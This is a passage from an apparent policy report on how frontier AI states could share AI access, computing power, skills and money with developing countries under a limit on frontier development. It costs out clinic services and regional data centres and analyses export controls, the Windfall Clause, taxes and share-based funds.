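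Countries outside such a programme can still gain from it. Between April and July 2026, organisations with early access to Mythos found at least 129,000 verified software flaws. Once developers repair them, everyone who uses the software is safer. Anthropic's Cyber Mission, announced in October (Anthropic, 2026), also offers free scans to open-source projects, whose code most other software depends on. Sharing results gives away little of the dangerous capability, and nobody can withdraw a repair that has already reached users. This approach works for problems that many countries share, such as faulty software or malaria, but much less well for running a particular country's clinics.

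A locally hosted copy of a model runs under licence on computers inside the recipient country, so patients' records can stay there and a broken undersea cable does not stop the service. If the provider's staff run the computers, they can monitor use and shut the model down, although the host government could seize the machines. If the recipient runs them, the provider has to trust it to follow the licence, and somebody could steal the weights. A leak would be as irreversible as an open release, but a licence is easier to enforce against a named hospital network than against anonymous downloaders.

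Both frontier states already treat access to AI as a matter for export controls, but they differ on which kinds of access to restrict. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers the overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology, but not access to the same models through websites, apps and programming interfaces (*Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). A foreign hospital could therefore keep using a restricted Chinese model over the internet, but a Chinese company would need permission to install it on the hospital's own servers.

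The draft is relatively lenient on open-weight models, even though they are hard to control once released. It excludes technology that is already public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. A social media account affiliated with Chinese state television said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). The draft would prohibit some exports outright, including the core technology of large models trained on nationally sensitive data and of AI agents that serve defence, government or critical infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Consultation on the draft closed on 15 November.

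The American order of June, by contrast, restricted hosted access itself. The exemption in the Chinese draft is only current policy and could change, so Chinese hosted models are not necessarily the safer choice. Reuters reported in July that Chinese authorities had discussed with large companies whether to restrict foreign access to the most advanced models. Using suppliers from both countries would protect a recipient better than relying on either government's rules, provided its software can switch between suppliers. A condition that recipients use only one country's models would remove that protection.

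### Open-weight release

Downloading a model is the only arrangement that lets a country keep it whatever happens to its developer or to relations with the developer's government, provided the country has the computers to run it. Local engineers can also adapt the model to a language or legal system without asking permission, and the Indian government's AI programme relies on open models for this reason. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a count by the code-sharing site GitHub of nearly 150,000 open generative-AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as a year earlier, with many new contributors from Africa, Asia and Latin America.

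Once a model file is on thousands of computers, nobody can recall it, which gives recipients security but takes control away from the developer. Nor can anyone watch how people use it or correct a flaw in every copy. Users can cheaply remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new data. Özcan and colleagues also cite research in which well-meaning users weakened safeguards by accident, and standard tests often missed the change. A health ministry that fine-tuned a model on local medical records could do this without knowing. Licences offer little protection either. Meta's terms forbade military use, yet Chinese military researchers allegedly used its open-weight models.

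Justen counts unmonitored access to the most powerful models as power sharing, meaning a transfer that changes the balance of power between giver and receiver. An open-weight release goes further because it gives the same power to everyone, including criminals and states outside the agreement. A frontier state might accept the risk of giving a model to Brazil, but an open-weight release could not limit the model to Brazil.

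Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered approach in which a developer releases a model openly only after tests give credible evidence that its risks are manageable. The developer could provide hosted access first, observe how people misuse the model, and publish the weights later if the problems proved manageable. The rule would have to bind all developers because, as Özcan and colleagues point out, one company can currently freely publish a type of model that another considers too dangerous to release.

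Models that are already open would stay in circulation under a development limit, and they would keep their value longer because better models would replace them more slowly. Future releases are harder to predict. Under the ceiling in the November 2025 treaty draft, new open models would have to be fairly small by today's standards. More capable open models could come only from companies opening their existing closed models.

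Companies that publish their models would have less reason to do so under a limit on frontier development. A company loses little by publishing last year's model when it has a better one to sell, but under a limit, last year's model might be its main product for years. Governments would probably object as well, since a published frontier model would give anyone outside the agreement a head start. An outsider could improve the published model with a small fraction of the computing power needed to train one from scratch, so inspectors who count large chip clusters would be less likely to notice.

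A limit could also make open releases safer. Without a race to launch the next model, testers could study one for a year before deciding whether to release it openly. Meanwhile, others could repair the software or strengthen the biological defences that it threatens. This only works if the decision depends on what the model can do. Training methods keep improving, so a rule that allowed open release of any model trained under the limit would, within a few years, allow the release of models that would be considered too dangerous to release today.

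### The cost of supplying a country's clinics

Suppose a country of 20 million people has 1,000 public clinics, each of which sees 50 patients a day on 300 days a year. That makes 15 million consultations a year. At each one, a nurse describes the symptoms and the model suggests questions, possible diagnoses and treatment under the national guidelines.

Providers charge by the token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If each consultation takes 4,000 tokens of input, mostly instructions and guidelines, and 1,500 tokens of output, including the model's intermediate reasoning, the input costs 3.2 cents and the output 6 cents. The total is 9.2 cents per consultation, or $1.38 million a year. If 3,000 of the input tokens are the same every time, the provider can store them and charge $0.20 per million to read them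 again. This cuts the yearly bill to about $1.03 million, excluding any storage charge.

The clinics also need power, an internet connection and a model that works in their patients' languages. The other figures in the table are rough assumptions, chosen to give a sense of scale.

| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model use | 15 million consultations at 9.2 cents | $1.38 million |
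| Connectivity | $50 a month per clinic | $0.60 million |
| Electricity | A $3,000 solar and battery kit in half the clinics, lasting five years | $0.30 million |
| Devices | Two $200 tablets per clinic, lasting three years | $0.13 million |
| Language work | Translation, recordings and medical checks in two languages | $0.50 million |
| Training and support | $500 per clinic | $0.50 million |
| Total | | $3.41 million |

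The total is about 23 cents per consultation, or 17 cents per inhabitant. Model use accounts for 40% of it, so even if a company offered its model free, the country would still have to pay the other $2 million. A donor should probably fund the connections and the language work first, because they would still be useful if the clinics switched to another model.

The estimate for model use could easily be off by several times. If each consultation took ten exchanges of this length, the model would cost nearly $14 million. Models also tend to split text in smaller languages into more tokens than the same text in English, and if a language needed twice as many, the bill would double. Questions about infections might trigger Fable's biology safeguards, in which case a weaker model would answer. The country would have to test for this before relying on the service.

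Price cuts have the opposite effect. Quartz lists Mythos Preview, the restricted model that Anthropic introduced in April 2026, at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. At that rate, the same consultations would have cost $4.3 million a year, three times the November figure. The sponsors of a scheme that started under a strict limit could not count on further cuts of this size. They would be wiser to promise a number of consultations than a sum of money, so that they, and not the clinics, would bear the risk of higher prices.

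Serving schools would cost much more, because pupils outnumber patients and would use a model every week. A million pupils with five exchanges a week for 40 weeks would make 200 million exchanges a year. At 9.2 cents each, these would cost $18.4 million, not including tablets or internet connections. But few school exercises need a frontier model, and an older or open-weight model at a tenth of the price would reduce the cost to about $1.8 million.

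## Sharing computing power and technical capacity

Hosted access would give a country's clinics a useful service but no control over the computers that run it. Governments that want that control ask for their own AI chips. Most limits on AI development restrict these chips, and a hospital's chips could train a new model if someone loaded different software.

The danger grows with the number of chips. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in training, so a cluster of N chips needs at least C ÷ (N × 10^15) seconds to perform C operations. The table applies this formula to the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues. It assumes each chip, with its share of the server, costs $31,000 and draws 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling.

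| H100 chips | Hardware cost | Power | Shortest time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $0.5 million | 24 kW | 2 years |
| 32 | $1 million | 48 kW | 1 year |
| 760 | $24 million | 1.1 MW | 15 days |
| 2,000 | $62 million | 3 MW | 6 days |
| 100,000 | $3.1 billion | 150 MW | 3 hours |

Real training runs rarely reach half the maximum speed, so they would take at least twice as long. An inspector who visits every six months could rule out a forbidden run on 32 chips just by counting them. With 2,000 chips, someone has to monitor what they are being used for from week to week.

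Many public services need only a small cluster. The 1,000 clinics in the earlier example would need about 2,600 tokens of output a second during an eight-hour day. If a server with eight H100s can produce 2,000 tokens a second from an open-weight model, four servers would be enough, with some room for busy periods. Those 32 chips would cost about $1 million, which is less than one year of hosted access to Fable 5.2. However, the clinics would get a weaker model and have to maintain it themselves.

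### Four ways to supply computing power

The fastest way for a donor to start is to give a university or ministry credits to rent chips from a foreign cloud company. Unlike a subscription to a hosted model, credits let users choose their own software. To enforce a cap on training, the cloud company has to check who each customer is and how many chips it uses for how long, both of which it already records for billing. It can then limit each customer's total operations without reading the customer's data. A customer could still evade the cap by splitting a training run between several companies, so the companies would have to report large jobs to a common inspector.

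Cloud credits leave the recipient dependent on the cloud company and its government. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends that development banks help pay for computing in poorer countries, with published eligibility criteria and independent review. It also recommends open standards and portable workloads, so users can move their work if a supplier cuts them off. Bioni and colleagues ask the G7 to guarantee access to computing power as well as models.

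A development limit could free some of the chips for such a scheme. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes slowing AI by having companies move computing power away from research on new capabilities. In the paper's illustration, this research takes 66% of a company's computing power without a slowdown and 20% with one. The company would probably sell most of the freed capacity to its customers, but an agreement could reserve a share for poorer countries.

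Several countries could instead buy a regional data centre together. This would give them more control than credits, but they would have to agree on where to put it and how many hours each country gets. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that computing power is easy to meter and to withhold from others, so it is usually not shared. The host government could also seize the machines or cut off its partners. Dividing the chips between two or three countries would limit the damage but raise running costs.

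The consortium's operator would have to record each customer and job, and outside inspectors would check those records and confirm that no chips had disappeared. Chip counts are fairly reliable, but records of how the chips were used are less so, because the operator answers to the governments that might want to cheat.

Some advocates of pooling want to build frontier models, which a limit would forbid. The Paris Peace Forum's *A blueprint for multinational advanced AI development*, from November 2025, urges middle powers to combine their computing power and talent to build their own. It estimates that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the European Union 5%. Under a strict limit, a joint facility could still run existing models and train specialised ones, but its members would have to give up frontier development, their main reason for building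 it.

A third possibility is to supply chips for inference only. Inference works on small groups of chips, whereas training a large model takes thousands that constantly exchange data. A supplier could therefore deliver chips that are poorly suited to training, either because the connections between them are slow or because they are designed mainly for inference. Both approaches make it harder to use the chips for training, but not impossible, because researchers have found ways to train over slow connections.

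Checking how ordinary chips are used is harder. Developers now often train a model by having it attempt many tasks and adjusting it based on the results. Most of the computing goes into the attempts, which look like ordinary inference. A finished model can also carry out forbidden research using only inference.

Dean and Larsen propose that companies log every job's chip-hours, user, model and purpose. They concede that this basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but argue that additional auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. That may be accurate enough to show that a large company has shifted its priorities, but it is too imprecise to verify a fixed ceiling. If 6% of the time on 2,000 chips went unexplained, a secret run could use the equivalent of 120 chips and reach 10^24 FLOP in about 14 weeks at full speed.

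Finally, a scheme could supply chips for training below the threshold. The easiest way to police this is to keep each cluster small. A scheme could give a hundred universities 16 chips each, or 1,600 in total, and none of them could reach the threshold alone in less than two years. National science agencies could count the chips, and the treaty body could visit occasionally. Larger clusters need an inspector who adds up the operations used to train each model, including those from earlier runs, since a developer could otherwise build a forbidden model through a series of permitted runs. As training methods improve, the safe size of a cluster would shrink.

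### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) contains the most developed plan for making chip supply conditional on regulation. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state without certified regulation of frontier AI. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would set the standards and monitor compliance. A state that failed certification could change its rules and apply again.

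Belfield outlines four phases. Chipmakers and large buyers would first record every advanced chip in a registry, which could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Next, a chain of custody would make each holder responsible for its chips, and auditors would check a random sample. Manufacturers would then add security features to the chips, possibly including location checks and remote shutdown. In the last phase, members would withhold chips from countries outside the agency.

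The plan relies on chip production being unusually concentrated. Many steps depend on one to three companies, all in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea, so a few governments could run the plan. It would also not affect ordinary electronics. Belfield and his co-authors estimate that it would cover less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

Belfield wants to supervise frontier training, not stop it, but the agency could make a compute cap one of its conditions. The result would resemble Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", in which states accept regulation in return for chips and other benefits. But under Belfield's plan, a certificate would only give a poor country permission to buy chips. The country would still have to find the money, and it would need a competent AI regulator before it could import a large cluster. Most of the practical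 help would have to come from the agency's second task, promoting access and benefit sharing.

A strict limit would also weaken the threat of cutting off chip supplies, which backs the agreement. Belfield argues that countries cannot stockpile chips because each generation is soon out of date, so a state that loses its supply quickly falls behind. But if nobody may train larger models, old chips stay competitive for longer. The treaty draft's restrictions on designing more efficient chips would extend that period further. A government that planned to break the rules could buy chips while it was certified and rely on them for years.

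Belfield acknowledges that his agreement would encourage smuggling and domestic chip industries, would divide countries into haves and have-nots, and could antagonise China. He replies that American export controls already do all this, and that his agreement would at least offer excluded countries a way to regain access. This is a good answer for countries that the controls already shut out, but the agreement would place a new condition on countries that can now buy chips freely.

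Including China is the larger difficulty. Belfield expects that the agency would probably start with American allies only, but a worldwide limit on frontier development would require China to join. If China accepted the same cap and inspections as the United States, it would presumably expect the same right to buy chips.

### The American chip rule of November 2026

The United States already decides who may buy many of these chips, without a treaty or an international agency. A rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires exporters to get a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know that it will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" computing power is 12 million units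 of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. That is roughly 760 H100 chips, at about 15,800 units each.

The rule closes a gap in American controls on remote use. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in 2009 and 2014 that renting out computing power over a network did not count as an export. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that no one could legally ship to China. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the existing restrictions this way.

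Officials chose a test that is fairly easy to apply, because it depends mainly on where the customer has its headquarters, which a data centre can usually establish, and much less on what the customer computes. Enforcing the exemption for recommendation systems used by online shops and social media companies will require some knowledge of what the customer is computing. Enforcing a limit on frontier development would require that knowledge for every large customer.

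Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked" ones that share work as a unit. A pooled regional network with sites in three countries could therefore count as one facility. The control also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after receiving the chips. An African consortium that wanted to sell spare capacity to a Chinese company would have to take both rules into account, even if its own members were free to import the chips.

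Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, whoever the customer is, because American officials see a higher risk that chips sent there will end up in China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt, subject to reporting. A group of Brazilian universities would have to wait for a licence for chips that an American cloud company could install nearby without one. This favours rented computing power over local ownership, the opposite of what a government seeking independence wants.

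The effects appeared within days. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Singapore began to assess a rule that could end the region's data-centre boom. *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (TechSpot, 2026) describes a halt in shipments while Nvidia and its partners work out how to comply. Host governments also have reason to be cautious, because Washington may impose import restrictions or new licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

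Under a licence requirement, Washington could still permit approved sharing schemes by giving them a standing licence in return for inspections. But the same rule formally repealed most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system with different terms for different groups of countries. The Trump administration had declined to enforce it amid protests from industry and American allies. An agreement like Belfield's would probably meet similar resistance unless those allies helped to write it.

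### The G20 as a forum for sharing

The G20 has the advantage of including the United States and China as well as large developing countries such as India, Brazil and Indonesia. In a 2024 brief, T20 Brasil, a network of research institutes that advised the G20 that year, called for an agreement to make decisions about computing power less unilateral. It also opposed remote controls on chips unless countries had agreed to them, which would rule out parts of Belfield's third phase. On 24 September 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which had earlier published the framework by Adan and colleagues, published *Equitable Compute Cooperation and the Role of the G20*.

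*The G20 AI Prosperity Objectives*, which the G20 (2026) issued in North Carolina on 2 September, open with productivity, industrial growth and the widespread adoption of AI across its members. These goals could support a programme of cloud credits more easily than a transfer of chips to non-members. The G20 works by consensus and has no inspectors, so it could set terms for a scheme but would need another body to enforce them.

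T20 South Africa's *Unlocking AI capacity in low and middle income countries* (2025) proposes a common method for valuing contributions of data, computing power and experts' time. This would stop a cloud company from claiming credit for a donation at an inflated list price, and would let a country count recordings in its own languages as part of its contribution.

### What a regional data centre would cost

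*Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, a World Bank paper (Lokshin, 2026), uses a trade model of 85 countries to test the common argument that developing countries should host data centres because their electricity is cheap. The cost of producing computing power differs by only 12% to 20% between countries, because hardware accounts for most of the cost and sells at world prices. Expensive loans, unstable regulation or foreign customers' distrust can easily wipe out the advantage of cheap power.

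A rough budget for 2,000 H100s shows why. Apart from the chip price used above, the figures are assumptions.

| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | $62 million, lasting five years | $12.4 million |
| Building, power supply and cooling | $36 million, lasting 15 years | $2.4 million |
| Interest | 10% on half the investment, on average | $4.9 million |
| Electricity | 3 MW at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour | $2.6 million |
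| Staff, repairs and connections | | $3.0 million |
| Total | | $25.3 million |

Halving the price of electricity would save $1.3 million a year, or about 5%. Raising the interest rate from 10% to 15% would add almost twice that amount to the annual cost. A development bank that lent at a low rate or guaranteed the loan would therefore help more than a government that subsidised power. The centre would still need a steady 3 megawatts, and backup generators would add to the cost where the grid often fails.

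Low demand could cost more than either. An hour on one chip costs $1.44 at full use, but each useful hour costs $4.81 if the chips are busy only 30% of the time. *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access*, Digital Watch's record of a session at India's AI summit in February 2026, includes a warning about underused "white elephants". India plans to offer more than 38,000 publicly supported chips, but it has a large software industry to use them. A group of small countries would do better to start with credits, measure demand for a year or two, and then decide how much to build.

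Some advocates want an international fund to close the gap in computing power. *Bridging the compute divide*, a 2025 session proposal at the Internet Governance Forum, outlines a Global Alliance for Computational Power modelled on the vaccine alliance Gavi. *Building a Global Alliance for Compute Power*, by the Brazilian institute ITS Rio, credits Gavi with helping to prevent over 17 million future deaths since 2000. Like Gavi, a fund that bought for many countries at once could negotiate lower prices. But it would have to keep paying, because a clinic needs computing power every day, whereas a vaccine may protect a child for life. It would also compete for scarce chips with some of the world's richest companies.

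### Skills, data and research on local languages

Much of the work that developing countries need fits under even a strict limit on training compute. Training a standard language model takes roughly 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Adapting a model of 70 billion parameters to a new language with one billion tokens takes about 4 × 10^20 FLOP. Training a model of 8 billion parameters from scratch on 200 billion tokens takes just under 10^22 FLOP, the level below which the treaty draft requires no permission. Few African languages have anywhere near 200 billion tokens of digital text, so for them the shortage of data matters far more than the limit.

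Funding recordings, translations and tests in local languages would build capacity while adding almost nothing to frontier capability, and so would funding courses on running open-weight models, adapting them and checking their answers. Dennis and colleagues recommend that donors interested in development fund basic digital infrastructure and useful applications immediately, since both are promising and low-risk. Chips alone would achieve less. Velasco and Adan (2026), in *Financing the AI Triad*, treat computing power, data and algorithms as things poorer countries must finance together to build a local AI industry.

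Countries with similar problems can share much of this work. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that developing countries could get more from what they already have by pooling resources and comparing experience, but that their forms of cooperation do not yet suit AI. For example, neighbours that speak the same language could split the cost of one speech model and publish it for all to use.

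Hospitals can train a model together without pooling their records. In federated learning, each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients' data and sends only its changes to the model to a coordinator, which averages them into a shared version. This protects privacy and requires only small local clusters. Training a tool to read X-rays would stay far below any proposed limit on computing power. But the same technique could help someone hide a large training run across many sites, so a limit would have to count the operations at all of them together.

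The treaty draft would, however, forbid members to teach advanced training methods, such as ways to get more capability from each operation. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends "controlled" flows of computing power, algorithms and data to developing countries, and control would have to be tightest for those training methods.

Training in safety testing and inspection has a better balance of benefit and risk. Enforcing a limit would take many people who can test models, audit data centres and trace chips, and developing countries could supply a fair share of them. Their governments would then have their own experts to judge whether the frontier states were keeping the agreement. Some graduates would leave for better-paid jobs at AI companies abroad, as engineers from poorer countries already do, so a scheme would have to pay for jobs at home as well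 as courses.

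## Sharing money

Dennis and colleagues think recipients may value money more than AI resources or access of equal worth, because a health ministry, for example, can spend money on mosquito nets as easily as on model subscriptions. The main difficulties are finding a source of revenue that would last under a development limit and finding someone with the power to collect it.

| Scheme | What the payment comes from | Who collects | What sets the amount | What backs the claim |
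|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Very large company profits | A body named in the contract | A schedule agreed in advance | Contract law |
| Profit tax plus foreign aid | Company profits | The national tax office | Tax rates and yearly aid budgets | Tax law at home, nothing abroad |
| Levy on revenue or computing | Sales, chips or hours of chip use | The national tax office, perhaps on behalf of a fund | A fixed rate | Tax law and chip records |
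| Shareholding fund | Dividends and sales of shares | The fund | Company boards and the stock market | Shareholders' rights |
| Fixed contributions | National budgets | A global fund | A treaty | Whatever penalties the treaty contains |

The money from any of these could go to governments, to projects or directly to individuals.

### The Windfall Clause

Under a Windfall Clause, a company promises in advance to donate part of its profits if they ever become enormous relative to the world economy. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes measuring pre-tax profits as a share of gross world product, the combined output of all countries. Its illustrative schedule has bands like an income tax. The company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that.

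In their example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% on the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion), and 20% on the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488.12 billion, a little under a tenth of its profit.

World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year, which gives these thresholds:

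| Yearly profit | Rate on this part | Total owed at the top of the band |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $120 billion | 0% | Nothing |
| $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% | $10.8 billion |
| $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% | $2.17 trillion |
| Above $12 trillion | 50% | No maximum |

When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, Saudi Aramco was the only company whose estimated profits passed the first threshold. Apple, the most profitable technology company of 2018, earned about 0.06% of world output. Nvidia has since passed the threshold. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) gives Nvidia's net income for the quarter to 25 October as $65.3 billion. At that rate, Nvidia would earn $261 billion a year, or 0.22% of world output, and would owe about $1.4 billion a year if it had signed. The actual payment would be slightly higher, because the schedule counts profit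 before tax.

OpenAI and Anthropic, which make most of their money by selling access to their models, are far below the threshold. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at an annual rate of $100 billion by July. Even if the two merged and had no costs, they would owe nothing. Google also builds frontier models, and its parent company, Alphabet, earned about $132 billion in 2025, mostly from advertising. That is just above the threshold, so Alphabet would owe a small sum. If all four companies had signed, most of the money would come from Nvidia.

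A signed clause would be a contract between the company and a distributor, which receives the money and passes it on. American courts usually enforce pledges to charities. Shareholders might object that directors have no right to give away so much, but O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing. Their example is a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of owing $488 billion every year from 2060 onwards. With future payments discounted at 10% a year, the promise has an expected cost of $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor of 2015 gave that year.

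That argument has weakened as AI has improved. By the same formula, a 20% chance of the same payments starting in ten years would cost about $340 billion. A board would find that cost much harder to defend. O'Keefe and colleagues foresaw this and called the project time-sensitive.

O'Keefe and colleagues also address the obvious ways to cheat. The contract would count the profits of all subsidiaries wherever they earn them, so moving money to a tax haven would not help. If a company sold its AI business to one that had not signed, the sale price would count as profit. A company could not lawfully pay out all its money as dividends while it owed the donation. But a company that earned more than 1% of world output could outspend almost anyone in court. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest requiring it to pay the distributor's legal fees, or to give the distributor any AI that would help the company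 win the case. They admit that no contract can guarantee the rule of law.

OpenAI tried something similar inside its own structure. It capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and the excess would go to its non-profit parent. In October 2025 it completed a restructuring that removed the caps and instead gave the non-profit a stake of about 26%. Dennis and colleagues had earlier reported that the company wanted to become more attractive to investors. A promise to an independent distributor would be harder to renegotiate because the distributor would have to agree.

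### Taxes on profits, revenue and computing

A government can also tax companies that would never volunteer to pay. *Democratising AI* (2023) notes a concern that taxes may be insufficient if a few AI companies earn monopoly profits, and presents the Windfall Clause as a middle way. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a tax would often be more legitimate than a private promise and more likely to be paid. Their main objection is that the taxing country would spend most of the money on its own citizens.

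The simplest international version, which Dennis and colleagues describe, is for frontier states to tax AI profits and raise their foreign aid. These states could enforce the tax, but nobody could force them to give the aid, which a parliament can cut in any budget. In 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the United Nations aid target of 0.7% of national income.

Profits are also an unreliable tax base in a young industry. Anthropic had $16.95 billion in revenue in the third quarter, twelve times as much as a year earlier, but its computing bill erased the profit (MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026)). A 10% tax on its operating profit would have raised $97 million in the second quarter and nothing in the third. A 1% levy on revenue would have raised $170 million in the third quarter. But a company making a loss would still have to pay the levy, and would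 probably pass some of the cost on to its customers.

Some of the newer proposals come from the AI industry. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, suggested to Axios a "token tax" of perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of a model. At July 2026 revenue levels, OpenAI and Anthropic would together pay $3 billion a year. In October 2025, Anthropic published a list of policy ideas that included taxes on computing and national wealth funds with stakes in AI. It matters that a company is willing to discuss taxes it would have to pay. But these ideas were mainly responses to job losses at home, and the revenue would go to a national treasury with no obligation to share it with other countries.

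A levy could instead fall on chip sales. Nvidia's data-centre business took in $107.6 billion in the October quarter, so a 1% levy on its sales would raise about $4.3 billion a year. A registry built to enforce a development limit, such as Belfield's, would already record who buys advanced chips. A treaty could require the chipmaker's home state to collect the levy and forward it to a fund.

A charge on hours of use would also cover chips already in service. At 5 cents an hour for each chip, it would add $876,000 a year to the $25.3 million bill of the 2,000-chip regional data centre costed earlier. A scheme meant to help developing countries would have to exempt such a centre or refund the charge. Even then, clinics and schools that use foreign models would pay a little more unless their suppliers absorbed the cost.

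### Tax competition and double claims

A company that owns an AI model can easily report the profit from it in a low-tax country by assigning the rights to a subsidiary there and having the rest of the company pay the subsidiary to use them. Governments that want the investment may then compete by cutting their tax rates. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) has a chapter on how corporate taxes affect other countries, including how tax competition affects developing countries' revenue in the long term.

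One remedy is a common minimum rate. An international minimum tax of 15% already exists, but in January 2026 the participating governments agreed to exempt American-based groups from its main top-up rules, and most frontier developers are American. Governments could instead tax something that cannot easily move. Customers stay where they are, so a country could tax sales to its own residents. Chip factories are also slow and expensive to relocate. This favours a levy on chip sales over one on chip use, because a heavy charge on use in one country would push new data centres into another.

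Several authorities could also claim the same money. The company's home country would tax its profits, countries where its customers live might tax its sales, and the distributor would expect a donation. American law lets a company deduct donations of up to 10% of its taxable income. On the illustrative schedule, a company whose profits reached 2% of world output would owe 10.45% of those profits, which is over that limit. In the 20% band, a company that paid American federal tax at 21% and got no further deduction would lose 41 cents of each extra dollar of profit to the donation and tax combined.

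O'Keefe and colleagues would let a signatory ask an independent body to reduce its donation if a suitable tax already serves the same purpose. A well-designed global tax would qualify, unlike a poorly designed national one. They concede that it would be very hard to write this distinction into the contract in advance.

The usual way to keep an international levy from taxing a company twice would be a tax credit. A company that paid $1 billion to the fund would owe its home treasury $1 billion less. But the home treasury would bear the whole cost, so the levy would amount to foreign aid from the frontier state. That state would have to accept the loss of revenue openly when it negotiated the scheme, or it would probably withdraw the credit later.

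### Shares in AI companies

A fund that owned shares would not have to wait for a windfall. Dennis and colleagues describe a multilateral version of the "AI Growth Bond", an idea from Casey, Roy and Rockall (2024). A public body or group of governments would buy shares along the AI supply chain and distribute the dividends. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss a related plan, the Sovereign Automation Fund, which could also give everyone in the world a vote on how to use the pooled shares. Large public funds already exist in other fields, such as Norway's oil fund, which was worth over $1 trillion when they wrote.

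A fund would have to get its shares somehow, and buying them is expensive. Nvidia's next quarterly dividend is 25 cents a share. At that rate, the company would pay about $24 billion a year on its roughly 24 billion shares, and a fund that held 1% of them would receive $240 million. Even if Nvidia were worth only ten times its yearly profit, that 1% would cost $26 billion. Nvidia also spends heavily on buying back its own shares, but a fund would have to sell some of its holding to get cash from the buybacks.

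Companies could donate shares instead. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a Windfall Clause that pays in non-voting shares, or in bonds that convert into shares once profits reach a set level. Under the cash version, investors might prefer a rival that had not signed. Donating shares would solve this problem, because a signatory could give new investors a claim on profits that ranked ahead of the donated shares.

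Boards are likely to resist a fund that wants a say in how they run the company. Many can adopt a "poison pill", which makes it prohibitively expensive for an outsider to acquire more than 10% or 15% of the shares. A government could take shares by force, but in the United States it might have to compensate the owners.

Share prices can also fall sharply. The PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026, 24/7 Wall St. reported that December (*Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*). A global fund that held $100 billion in these shares and paid out 4% of its value each year would have cut its yearly payment from $4 billion to $3 billion. If it had based payments on its average value over five years, the payment would have fallen only to $3.8 billion at first, but a long slump would have reduced it further.

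The fall reflected investors' lower confidence in the future rather than a collapse in current earnings. Nvidia reported in November that its profit had roughly doubled in a year. The IMF had already warned in October about the financial frenzy around AI (Associated Press' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026)). A scheme based on Nvidia's profits would have collected more than the year before, while a fund that held chip shares lost value.

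Shares in AI companies are an especially awkward way to compensate countries for accepting a development limit. Much of an AI company's share price reflects hopes for products that a strict limit would forbid, so the price would probably fall when governments announced the agreement. Countries would lose part of their compensation by signing, and owning the shares would give them a financial interest in weakening the limit. A fund invested across the whole world economy would mostly avoid both problems, but its owners would gain less if AI companies did unusually well.

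### How much AI income it would take

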